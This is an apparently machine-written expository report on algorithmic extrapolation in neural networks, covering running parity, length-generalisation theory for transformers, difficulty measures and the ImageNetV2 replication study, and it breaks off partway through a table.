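# Algorithmic extrapolation in neural networks: testing on problems harder than the training set

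## What it means to solve problems harder than those in the training set

Algorithmic extrapolation is the ability of a neural network to solve problems that are larger or need more computation than any in its training set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network's outputs match a set of worked examples. Many functions would match the same examples equally well, but they can differ widely on other inputs.

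Researchers mostly test a network on new examples from the same source as the training examples. These tests don't measure how well the network would do on harder problems, which do come up in use. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that long proofs and solutions are rare in the available collections of mathematics, so a network that has to deal with them gets little or no training at that length.

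Running parity is a convenient small case. The input is a string of bits. At each position the network has to output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on 10,000 random 32-bit strings and tested them on slightly longer ones. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) kept the training strings at 32 bits and raised the test length to 512 bits.

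A person can compute the running parity of a bit string with a single bit of memory. The bit starts at 0, and the person flips it whenever the next input bit is 1 and writes it down after each step. The rule is the same at position 500 as at position 5, so a network whose parameters encode it only needs to repeat it more times to process 512 bits. A memorised mapping from inputs to outputs does not extend to longer strings, because even a full table for 32-bit strings, with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) rows, would have no row for a 33-bit string.

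Some functions between the rule and the table get every 32-bit string right but fail on longer ones. One such function counts the ones up to each position and looks up the count in a list that marks the numbers from 0 to 32 as odd or even. A random 512-bit string contains about 256 ones, far more than the list covers. Anil and colleagues suspected that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, similarly count the ones in a string instead of updating the parity from left to right. The problem also arises with real numbers. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks learned to add them accurately within the training range without recovering the rule of addition.

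A network that has learned the right rule will still fail on harder problems if it cannot apply the rule enough times. An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. A recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and its user can run the block more times after training than during it. Bansal and colleagues used recurrent networks and got good results on 512-bit problems.

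### Instances, distributions and the usual test

An instance is one problem of a given kind, such as one bit string or one maze. A distribution assigns probabilities to instances, and its support is the set of instances with nonzero probability. In the parity task, the training distribution gives every 32-bit string the same probability, so its support is the set of all 32-bit strings, and a 512-bit string lies outside it.

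Researchers usually split their data into a training set, used to fit the model's parameters, and a test set, held out from training. If the examples in both sets are drawn independently from the same distribution, the evaluation is an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test.

Ten thousand strings are about 0.0002% of all 32-bit strings, so nearly every test string is new to the network, and it cannot pass such a test by memorizing the training examples. But the function with the list of counts would score 100%, as would the true rule. To tell the two apart, a tester has to use inputs outside the support of the training distribution, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did by making the training and test distributions disjoint.

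### Three senses of extrapolation

"Extrapolation" is a confusing term for problems outside the support of the training distribution, because it can have a geometric meaning, refer to any change of distribution, or refer more narrowly to a change in difficulty.

In the geometric sense, each instance is a point in space, with one coordinate for each pixel or bit. The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points; in two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction is interpolation if its input lies inside the hull and extrapolation otherwise. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that by this standard nearly all predictions on realistic data are extrapolation. The argument relies in part on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly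 from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion points, and an ImageNet image has 150,528 coordinates.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images and in a trained network's internal representations of them. When they used only 30 of the network's 512 internal coordinates, about 1% of ImageNet test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

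Any bit string that is not in the training set lies outside the convex hull of the training strings of the same length. If each string of length n is scored by the number of positions where it agrees with a new string v, then v scores n and every other string scores at most n − 1. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so no weighted average of the training strings can equal v. In the geometric sense, then, a network trained on 32-bit strings has already "extrapolated" if it passes an ordinary i.i.d. test of running parity on new 32-bit strings, so this sense of the word doesn't distinguish that test from one on 512-bit strings.

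Researchers disagree about which space to look at. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activity of a network's last hidden layer varies along only a few dimensions, and that most test points lie inside the hull in this smaller space. The geometric sense then depends on the choice of coordinates, which is another reason not to use it here. Neither side thinks a point's position relative to the hull is a good guide to whether the network will be right.

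In its broadest sense, extrapolation covers any move away from the training distribution. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) defines it broadly, as prediction on a domain larger than the support of the training distribution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat and dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. For images, *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) distinguishes changes of background, corruption (such as blur), texture and style. Any of these changes can greatly reduce a network's accuracy without making the problem bigger. For example, classifying a cartoon cat does not take a longer chain of reasoning than classifying a photographed one. Schwarzschild and colleagues set restyled and corrupted images aside because such changes do not increase scale or computational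 complexity.

This report is about extrapolation to greater difficulty, a special case of distribution shift. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a shift along "an intuitively defined difficulty axis". Defining difficulty by intuition causes considerable trouble, as the chess and maze cases below show. In a milder version of the shift, hard instances are present but rare in training and become common once people use the network.

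### Algorithmic extrapolation and its neighbours

Bansal and colleagues use "algorithmic extrapolation" to mean solving problems harder than those in the training set, and "logical extrapolation" to mean much the same thing. Knutson and colleagues list "upwards generalization" and "algorithmic reasoning" as other names for it.

Extrapolation is defined by what a network gets right, so success does not prove that the network uses a correct algorithm. Knutson and colleagues varied mazes by size, by whether more than one path led from the start, and by whether the maze contained loops. One network handled mazes far larger than its training examples but failed on some small ones with several paths from the start. It had extrapolated in size, but a correct maze algorithm would have solved those small mazes too.

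Length generalisation is algorithmic extrapolation with difficulty measured by input length. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) formally defines it as training on inputs of length at most L and testing on inputs longer than L. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) set a stronger condition in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, requiring a model trained on strings of bounded length to process strings of any length correctly. A network that is right at 512 bits meets the weaker condition but may still fail at 5,000, and no finite set of tests can establish that a network meets the stronger one.

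Easy-to-hard generalisation is a looser term. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, define it as performance on hard test data after training only on easy data, with difficulty based on a human measure such as school grade. A college physics question can be harder than a third-grade one because it requires knowledge that few people have, even if it takes no more reasoning steps.

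Hase and colleagues also gave the easy examples to language models already trained on large amounts of text. They could not rule out that this text contained the hard test questions, so good results in such an experiment are compatible with algorithmic extrapolation but do not establish it.

### Harder without being larger, and larger without being harder

Chess puzzles complicate the definition because they all use the same 8×8 board, so a harder puzzle can't be identified by its size. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to find the best move in mid-game positions from Lichess, an online chess server. Lichess rates each puzzle as if it were a player, raising its rating when people fail to solve it and lowering it when they succeed. The training set held 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385, and the test set held 100,000 rated above that.

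A puzzle rated 1,900 is thus harder than everything in the training set but no larger. Solving it counts as algorithmic extrapolation if people fail it because the winning sequence is longer and takes a deeper search. But people also overlook short combinations because the key move looks like a blunder, which raises the rating without increasing the computation needed. Success on highly rated puzzles is therefore good evidence of easy-to-hard generalisation, but only indirect evidence of algorithmic extrapolation.

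In a 59×59 maze with the goal three cells from the start, a search that spreads outwards from the start finds the goal sooner than in many 9×9 mazes. The maze technically meets the definition because it is larger than any in a 9×9 training set, but solving it shows little more than that the network can handle a large image. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) excludes this case by defining one instance as harder than another if its shortest solution is longer.

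Measuring difficulty by the computation required also has a weakness, because the amount depends on the method, and the method inside a trained network is usually unknown. Another way to solve a maze without loops is dead-end filling, which blocks off every cell with only one way out, other than the start and the goal, and repeats this until only the route is left. The work depends on the dead ends in the whole maze and hardly at all on the length of the route, so the big maze with the nearby goal may take many rounds. Knutson and colleagues found evidence that one maze-solving network works roughly like this. Maze size is still a tolerable measure for a whole test set, since larger random mazes tend to have both longer routes and longer dead ends, but it is unreliable for a single maze.

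### Measures of difficulty

Five kinds of measure are in common use.

| Measure | What it records | Easier and harder instances |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Bits, cells, words or lines in the input | 32 bits; 512 bits |
| Sequential steps | Operations that depend on earlier ones | A word problem with two steps; one with eight |
| Information given | How much of the solution the problem already contains | A Sudoku with 30% of cells blank; one with 50% blank |
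| Human rating | School grade, expert judgement or people's success rate | A chess puzzle rated 1,000; one rated 1,900 |
| Model failure rate | How often a pool of models answers wrongly | A question most models get right; one most get wrong |

Problems of the same size can require different numbers of steps, even within a single task. Anil and colleagues fixed the length of their parity strings at 30 bits and varied the number of ones. Each one changes the running parity, so it changes once in a string with a single one and 30 times in a string of 30 ones. For transformers, the number of ones was a more relevant measure of difficulty than length. They also found that, in short computer programs, the longest chain of dependent variables predicted failure better than the number of operations did.

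Tran and colleagues make Sudoku puzzles harder by blanking out more cells, which keeps the grid the same size but requires more steps to solve it.

Failure rate measures difficulty for the models being tested, but it blurs the distinction between greater difficulty and other changes of distribution. A smeared photograph that most models get wrong counts as "hard" by this measure, although it takes no more steps than a sharp one. The measure can also be circular if the models whose failures define the hard questions are then tested on those same questions. To guard against this, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked test questions by the answers of thousands of language models, using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. They then tested newer models that had played no part in the ranking, and these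 also did worse on the questions ranked harder.

Human ratings of a question's difficulty can disagree with how often models fail it. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in their data into ten bins by difficulty for models. The hardest bin included a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Two large open models of the time, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both got it wrong. Both correctly answered an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river, which was in the easiest bin. A test that trained on third-grade questions and moved up to eighth grade would have counted the dam question as harder than the ball question, although it was easier for these models.

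The two questions are extreme cases, but human measures and difficulty for models agree only weakly in general. Kordi and colleagues found rank correlations below 0.3 between most human measures and difficulty for models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on one set of school word problems, but −0.08 on a set of competition problems. The competition set contained only problems of the highest official level, which leaves less variation for any measure to detect. *RIDE* (2025) used 35 models and 2,000 mathematics questions and found a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and a model-based difficulty score.

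Human measures of difficulty still carry some information. Hase and colleagues compared seven measures, six human and one based on a model's errors, and found fairly low correlations among them. But by every measure, Llama 2 70B, the main model in their experiments, was less accurate on the harder groups of questions than on the easier ones. A measure can order large groups of questions correctly on average and still be of very little help in predicting which of two particular questions a model will get wrong.

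## What a score on same-distribution data proves, in theory

A score on an i.i.d. test is an average over instances of unequal difficulty. If p_b is the share of instances in difficulty band b and a_b is the model's accuracy in that band, then

expected accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + …

An i.i.d. test estimates this sum with the shares of the training distribution. Deployment has its own shares, and the total changes with them even if the model's accuracy in every band stays the same:

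| Band | Accuracy in the band | Share in training and test | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Medium | 90% | 9% | 30% |
| Hard | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| **Expected accuracy** | | **97.4%** | **80.5%** |

The test score depends very little on accuracy in the hard band. With the other accuracies unchanged, a model that failed every hard instance would score 97.2%, and one that solved them all would score 98.2%. In deployment, the same two models would score 76.5% and 96.5%.

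Testers can measure accuracy in each band separately. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a stratified evaluation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. If testers have an estimate of each band's share in deployment, they can then weight the bands by those shares. But a random test of 1,000 instances would contain only about ten hard ones, so a true accuracy of 20% on hard instances could easily be measured as 10% or 30%.

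Reweighting fails altogether for a band whose training share is zero, such as strings longer than 32 bits in the parity task. The sum multiplies that band's accuracy by zero, so the expected test score is the same whether the model solves all of the band's instances or none.

### Two functions that agree on every 32-bit string

Let truncated parity be the function that outputs the running parity at positions 1 to 32 and 0 at every later position. It matches true parity on every 32-bit string, so no number of these strings is enough to tell the two apart, in training or in testing. The same is true of the function that uses a list of counts.

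On random 512-bit strings, the running parities behave like fair coin flips, so truncated parity gets about half of the last 480 positions right. Its accuracy over all positions is about 53%, and its chance of getting a whole string right is 2^−480. One random 33-bit string would reveal the error half the time, and ten would almost certainly reveal it.

Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees about instances that a model has not seen. Suppose a learner chooses, from H possible functions, any one that fits all N training instances. A function that is wrong on at least a share ε of the distribution fits N independent instances with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is no more than e^(−εN). The chance that any such function survives is then at most H·e^(−εN). To push this chance below δ, the learner needs

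N ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a bound of this form for transformers, where ln H is roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of values each parameter can take. With 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each, about 555,000 training instances are enough to be 99% certain of an error rate below 1%.

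The bound assumes that test instances come from the same distribution as the training instances. Strings longer than 32 bits have probability zero under the training distribution, so testing on them violates this assumption, and mistakes on them add nothing to the error rate in the bound. Truncated parity therefore satisfies the bound with an error rate of 0.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

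Truncated parity is a contrived example, but ordinary training procedures also leave a model's behaviour on other data undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about equally good i.i.d. scores. When those models differ on other data, the behaviour the user gets depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training).

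Their simplest case is a simulated epidemic. In the standard model of infections, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average time they stay infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data therefore determine this difference but not β and D themselves. For example, β = 3.3 per day with D = 1/3 day and β = 0.35 per day with D = 20 days both give growth of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the model, the share of the population infected at the peak is about 0.4% in the first case and 58% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting started.

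They found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor can use any one of them in place of the others. The team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which of these variants they used. All of them were about equally accurate on people from the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from outside it. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so a predictor's score on the training population would have told a developer almost nothing about how well it transferred.

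The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points, but the team reports substantial ambiguity in how such models perform under distribution shift. None of the shifts tested made the problems larger, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about algorithmic extrapolation.

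D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best i.i.d. score requires the wrong rule. In one case they cite, a network that diagnosed skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved its predictions on the data it had, but would be missing when the network was put to use. Parity has no such conflict, because the true rule also scores 100% on 32-bit strings, so learning it need not lower accuracy on the i.i.d. test.

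### How networks continue beyond the data

If several functions fit the data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in the network and its training procedure favors one of these functions over the others. Researchers have worked out this bias for some simple networks.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* analyses feed-forward networks of such units trained by gradient descent, the usual method of reducing the error by changing the parameters in small steps. Away from the training data, these networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Let x = tv be the point at distance t along a direction v. For any step h, as t grows, the difference f(x + hv) − f(x) approaches β_v·h at the rate 1/t, where β_v is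 a constant slope.

A simple argument explains part of the theorem. Along a straight line, each unit in the first layer switches on or off at most once, so a two-layer network is exactly linear after the last switch. This argument doesn't show how far out the last switch is, so the theorem's main contribution is the rate. The proof covers two-layer networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which the network is extremely wide and training barely changes any single parameter. Networks in use have more layers and a limited width, and their parameters change considerably during training.

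Suppose such a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1. If it continues with the curve's slope at 1, it outputs 19 at x = 10 instead of 100. Computing parity from a count has the same weakness. If a ReLU network receives the number of ones and has learned which numbers from 0 to 32 are odd, its output has to alternate between high and low from one number to the next in that range. Once the output becomes a straight line, it can cross the threshold between "odd" and "even" at most once more, so beyond some count the network gives every number the same label.

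This bias helps when the target is linear. A second theorem in the same work shows that if the training data also cover every direction from the origin, the network's output approaches the target everywhere, including far outside the training range, as the number of examples goes to infinity. The coverage condition is hard to meet, and this proof, too, holds only in the tangent-kernel regime.

A designer can exploit this by building the nonlinear steps of an algorithm into the network and leaving only linear steps to be learned. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* illustrates this with shortest paths in a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges that have lengths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly updates its estimate d(u) of the distance from the start to each node u:

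new d(u) = the minimum, over all neighbours v, of d(v) + length of the edge from v to u

A graph neural network also updates each node's value from its neighbours' values, using the same small feed-forward network everywhere. If the architecture takes the minimum over neighbours, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers, which is linear. Many architectures take the sum instead, so the small network has to produce the effect of the minimum itself. Because that effect is nonlinear, the network is likely to fail outside the training range.

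The paper also proves a result for the simpler task of finding the largest number of edges at any node. Again in the tangent-kernel regime, a graph network with a built-in maximum learns the task correctly if the training graphs are varied enough by a precise criterion. Graphs in which every node has the same number of edges would not meet it. The general claim, that networks extrapolate well when they can imitate the algorithm with easily learned linear parts, is a hypothesis. It builds on a result about "algorithmic alignment" from the group's earlier *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2020), according to which a network needs fewer examples if its parts match the steps of an algorithm and each step is easy to learn. The proof of that earlier result assumes that the parts are trained one after another instead of all together, and it covers only new examples from the same distribution.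 The approach is also limited in practice, because someone who builds a minimum into a network for shortest paths already knows a good deal about the solution.

### The limit that fixed depth sets

Even the right inductive bias does not help if the network cannot carry out enough steps. Suppose each layer could only combine pairs of bits. Five layers would be enough to compute the parity of 32 bits, since 2^5 = 32, but 512 bits would need nine. No training method could make the five-layer network compute the parity of 512 bits.

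Transformers are less restricted, because a single layer can combine information from all positions at once. It does this through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Still, the number of layers does not grow with the input. Theorists express the resulting limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that transformers compute only functions in TC⁰, even if the precision of their numbers grows polynomially with the input length. Tracking the order of five objects through a long list of swaps is widely believed to lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If so, no transformer can do this in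 a single pass for lists of every length. A language model that writes out intermediate steps makes a new pass for each token it generates, so the limit does not apply to its whole answer.

However, depth does not explain why transformers have trouble with parity. Parity is well inside TC⁰, because counting gates make it easy to compute. As *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out, transformers can in principle express a range of tasks in TC⁰ but differ greatly in how well they extend them to longer inputs. A theory of length generalisation therefore has to identify the smaller class of tasks that transformers can compute and will also learn from short examples.

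### Which tasks should extend to longer inputs

The leading proposal is the RASP-L conjecture, which Hattie Zhou and colleagues put forward in 2024. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can do, and RASP-L is a version that restricts how a program may use the positions of symbols. The conjecture is that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. Zhou and colleagues supported this with experiments but did not prove it. They also did not define the language fully, so it was often impossible to prove that a task had no RASP-L program.

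Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. They used C-RASP, a precisely defined language whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing two counts. Another can check whether parentheses balance by testing that closing ones never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. Both programs work unchanged at any length. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, even one that can also look at nearby positions and use whether a position is odd or even. Such a program can tell whether a string of only a's has even length, because the position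 itself gives the answer.

For each length n, their learner takes the transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols, keeps those that match the target on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and picks one that is nearly the simplest of these. The measure of simplicity penalises layers, numerical precision, large parameters, and attention between distant symbols that depends only on their positions. For any task with a C-RASP program, once n exceeds some length N₀, every transformer picked this way is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the length on which it was fitted.

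The proof relies on the penalty staying bounded as n grows, so each transformer implements one of finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the fitted inputs are that long. Once the inputs are long enough, only correct algorithms remain.

Ordinary training differs greatly from this idealised learner because it uses only a sample of the inputs, may not find the simplest solution, and has no such explicit penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual way of initialising wide networks tends to keep the penalty on positional attention bounded. If so, the penalty roughly approximates a bias that training already has. The theorem also gives no value for N₀. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantees for a newer variant, C*-RASP, depend on the same kind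 of idealised learner. Despite these assumptions, trained transformers in Huang and colleagues' experiments largely succeeded and failed where the theory predicted.

A counting argument shows why some tasks fall outside the theory's guarantee. In the idealised transformers that the theorem covers, processing the second half of a 2N-symbol input requires only about C·log N bits of information about the first half, where C does not depend on N. Copying an arbitrary string requires all of its content, which takes a number of bits proportional to N. Huang and colleagues used this argument to show that copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers are not expressible. Copying becomes expressible when no symbol repeats, because the transformer can then find the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that followed it.

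The way a model encodes position can also limit extrapolation to longer inputs. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, studied a single attention unit that attends by position alone. If the unit encodes distances between positions, it transfers to longer inputs when the required distance is essentially constant and the encoding can single out that distance. Looking one symbol back meets this condition, but copying the first half of an n-symbol input into the second half does not, because the required distance is n/2 and grows with the input. If the unit instead learns a separate vector for each absolute position, training on 32 positions leaves the vector for position 33 undetermined. This is the same freedom that lets both true and truncated parity fit the training data. Real transformers combine many such units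 over several layers and also attend by content, so they can avoid these limits. For that reason, Han and colleagues say their main theorem does not cover addition and sorting.

### How long and how many the training strings must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues gives no value for N₀, so a developer cannot tell from it whether training on inputs 50 symbols long is enough or whether they must be 50 million long. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for C-RASP programs with counts nested only two deep.

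The proof uses equations between polynomials whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, one can construct a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it has none. Two programs that agree on all strings up to a sufficient training length agree on every string. If that length were computable, one could compare the constructed program with a program that rejects everything, checking only the finitely many strings up to that length, and learn whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all such equations. The result concerns the worst case, so short training lengths may still suffice for particular tasks. Earlier work found computable bounds for programs without nesting.

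Stronger guarantees are possible if every number in the transformer has a fixed precision, as on real hardware. Yang and colleagues showed that training on strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program is then sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. Since the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, the learner might need a doubly exponential number of examples. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced this to a single exponential by showing that whenever two programs of this kind differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". The learner therefore only has to see the strings with short descriptions, which are far fewer.

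Their bound may also explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. Parity restricted to strings with at most k ones has a C-RASP program, which checks whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. Yet transformers fail to generalize to longer strings on this task for k as small as 50. The program's size grows in proportion to k, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. Transformers do generalize to longer strings when the task is only to check whether there are more than k ones. A program for that task only has to store the number k, which takes about log k symbols, so the bound is polynomial in k. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because both bounds are upper limits and Zetzsche and colleagues did not prove that restricted parity needs exponentially many examples.

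Henry and colleagues asked how the length of the training strings trades off against their number in fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. A machine that never returns to a state it has left can track any disagreement between two such transformers. If the machine can change state at most C times, two transformers that agree on all strings of up to C symbols agree on all strings.

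A random string of K symbols may not take the machine to the end of its path. With an alphabet of s symbols, each new symbol moves it on with probability at least 1/s, so the chance of getting there is at least a(K), the probability of C or more successes in K trials with success rate 1/s. Henry and colleagues proved that the error rate on strings of any greater length is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by N·a(K), where N is the number of training strings. For s = 2 and C = 10 this works out as follows:

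| Training length K | a(K) | Strings needed, relative to a(K) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee for any number |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

Increasing the length from 10 to 20 cuts the required number of strings by a factor of about 600, while increasing it from 20 to 30 reduces the number only slightly further. Below the threshold, adding more strings provides no guarantee.

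The theorem covers two learners, one that picks any transformer fitting the training data and one that draws random parameters until the transformer fits. Gradient descent does neither, although networks that the team trained in the ordinary way showed a similar trade-off. The theorem's numbers are also far from practical, because Henry and colleagues proved that C must grow at least in proportion to the number of values that the transformer's numbers can take, which is about 4.3 billion at 32-bit precision. Parity is outside the theorem, because a machine that computes it keeps returning to states it has left as it switches between "odd" and "even". A fixed-precision transformer of this kind that is right on every 32-bit string must therefore be wrong at some greater length, however it was trained.

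## How many hard images ImageNet contains

Bansal and colleagues end their work on recurrent networks by noting that benchmarks like ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, do not account for the likelihood that a network will be given harder examples after training than during it. They add that developers cannot always know in advance how complex the problems in a field will get. They give no data for these claims, and their experiments did not use photographs. Other groups have measured how hard ImageNet's images are, and their results support part of what Bansal and colleagues wrote.

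### How annotators filtered the images

ImageNet sorts photographs by the nouns in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009, *ImageNet*) built it by querying several image search engines for each category, in English and four other languages, and collected more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about 10% of results from such searches show the right thing, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the candidates with a definition of the category and pick out the correct ones.

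An image entered the database only if a convincing majority of workers accepted it, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. Deng and colleagues had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images from each category, then calculated how likely an image was to belong to the category given any combination of votes. An image with two votes for and one against was 85% likely to show a cat, but only 68% likely to show a Burmese cat. Workers kept voting on each remaining image until this probability reached a set threshold.

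The votes remove wrong labels, but they can also remove correct ones that are hard to confirm. Suppose, for simplicity, that an image needs seven votes out of ten. A correctly labelled image that 95% of workers would recognise passes 99.9% of the time, while one that half of them would recognise passes 17% of the time. If the correctly labelled candidates were split equally between these two kinds, the harder kind would make up 15% of those that passed.

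Some images that people would struggle to name must have passed the filter, because workers only had to confirm a name, which is easier than coming up with one unaided. Deng and colleagues also encouraged them to accept images with partly hidden objects or cluttered backgrounds.

According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), training a model on ImageNet usually means using the 2012 edition of a yearly competition, which included only part of the database. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers chose 1,000 categories, took the training images from ImageNet and collected new images for testing. They filtered the new images with the same voting method used for ImageNet, so hard images became rarer in both sets.

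### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to test whether networks did as well on new images. They took candidates from Flickr, a photo-sharing site and a main source for ImageNet, and used only photographs from about the same years as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those in a given category. Each grid also contained some of the original test images, so the team could measure both sets in the same way.

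An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. For each category, Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the original images and drew ten new images to match it. After removing wrong labels by hand, they had 10,000 images, a set now known as ImageNetV2.

Every model did worse on the new set, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the sampling error for 10,000 images is at most about one point.

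A natural suspicion was that researchers had tuned their models to the original test images over the years. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite, with a relationship close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that was ten points better on the old images was about eleven points better on the new ones. This makes tuning an unlikely cause, although it could still have lowered every model's score by the same number of points.

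The team then drew two easier test sets from the same candidates. One contained only images with selection frequencies of at least 70%, and the other contained the ten most frequently selected images in each category.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 71% | – |
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% for every image | 85% | −3.2 |
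| Ten highest in each category | 93% | +2.1 |

On the easiest candidate images, the models scored slightly higher than on the original test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the matched set was probably a little harder than the original, and that the models generalized poorly to slightly harder images.

They also showed how one change in difficulty could affect good and bad models so regularly. In their simple model, each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. Its accuracy is then

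accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If σ stays the same and μ rises enough to lower the value in brackets by 0.34, an accuracy of 82.9% becomes 72.9% and one of 56.5% becomes 43.0%. Both results are within about a point of what the team measured. Recht and colleagues warn that the model is only an illustration, and a good fit does not prove that difficulty is the single cause.

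However, the table shows that workers selected the matched images slightly more often than the original ones. This is puzzling because it suggests that the matched images were, if anything, easier.

### Why the new images were harder than intended

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the puzzle to noise in the votes. About ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency could easily differ from its true one, the share of all possible workers who would select it. These errors average out for any one image, but not when someone chooses images by their measured frequency.

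Suppose there are only two kinds of image, easy ones that 90% of workers would select and hard ones that 60% would select. ImageNet has already passed a filter, so 800 of every 1,000 images are easy. Among the unfiltered candidates, only 200 of every 1,000 are. Ten workers judge each image, and the researcher matches images that received exactly eight votes:

| | ImageNet | Unfiltered candidates |
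|---|---|---|
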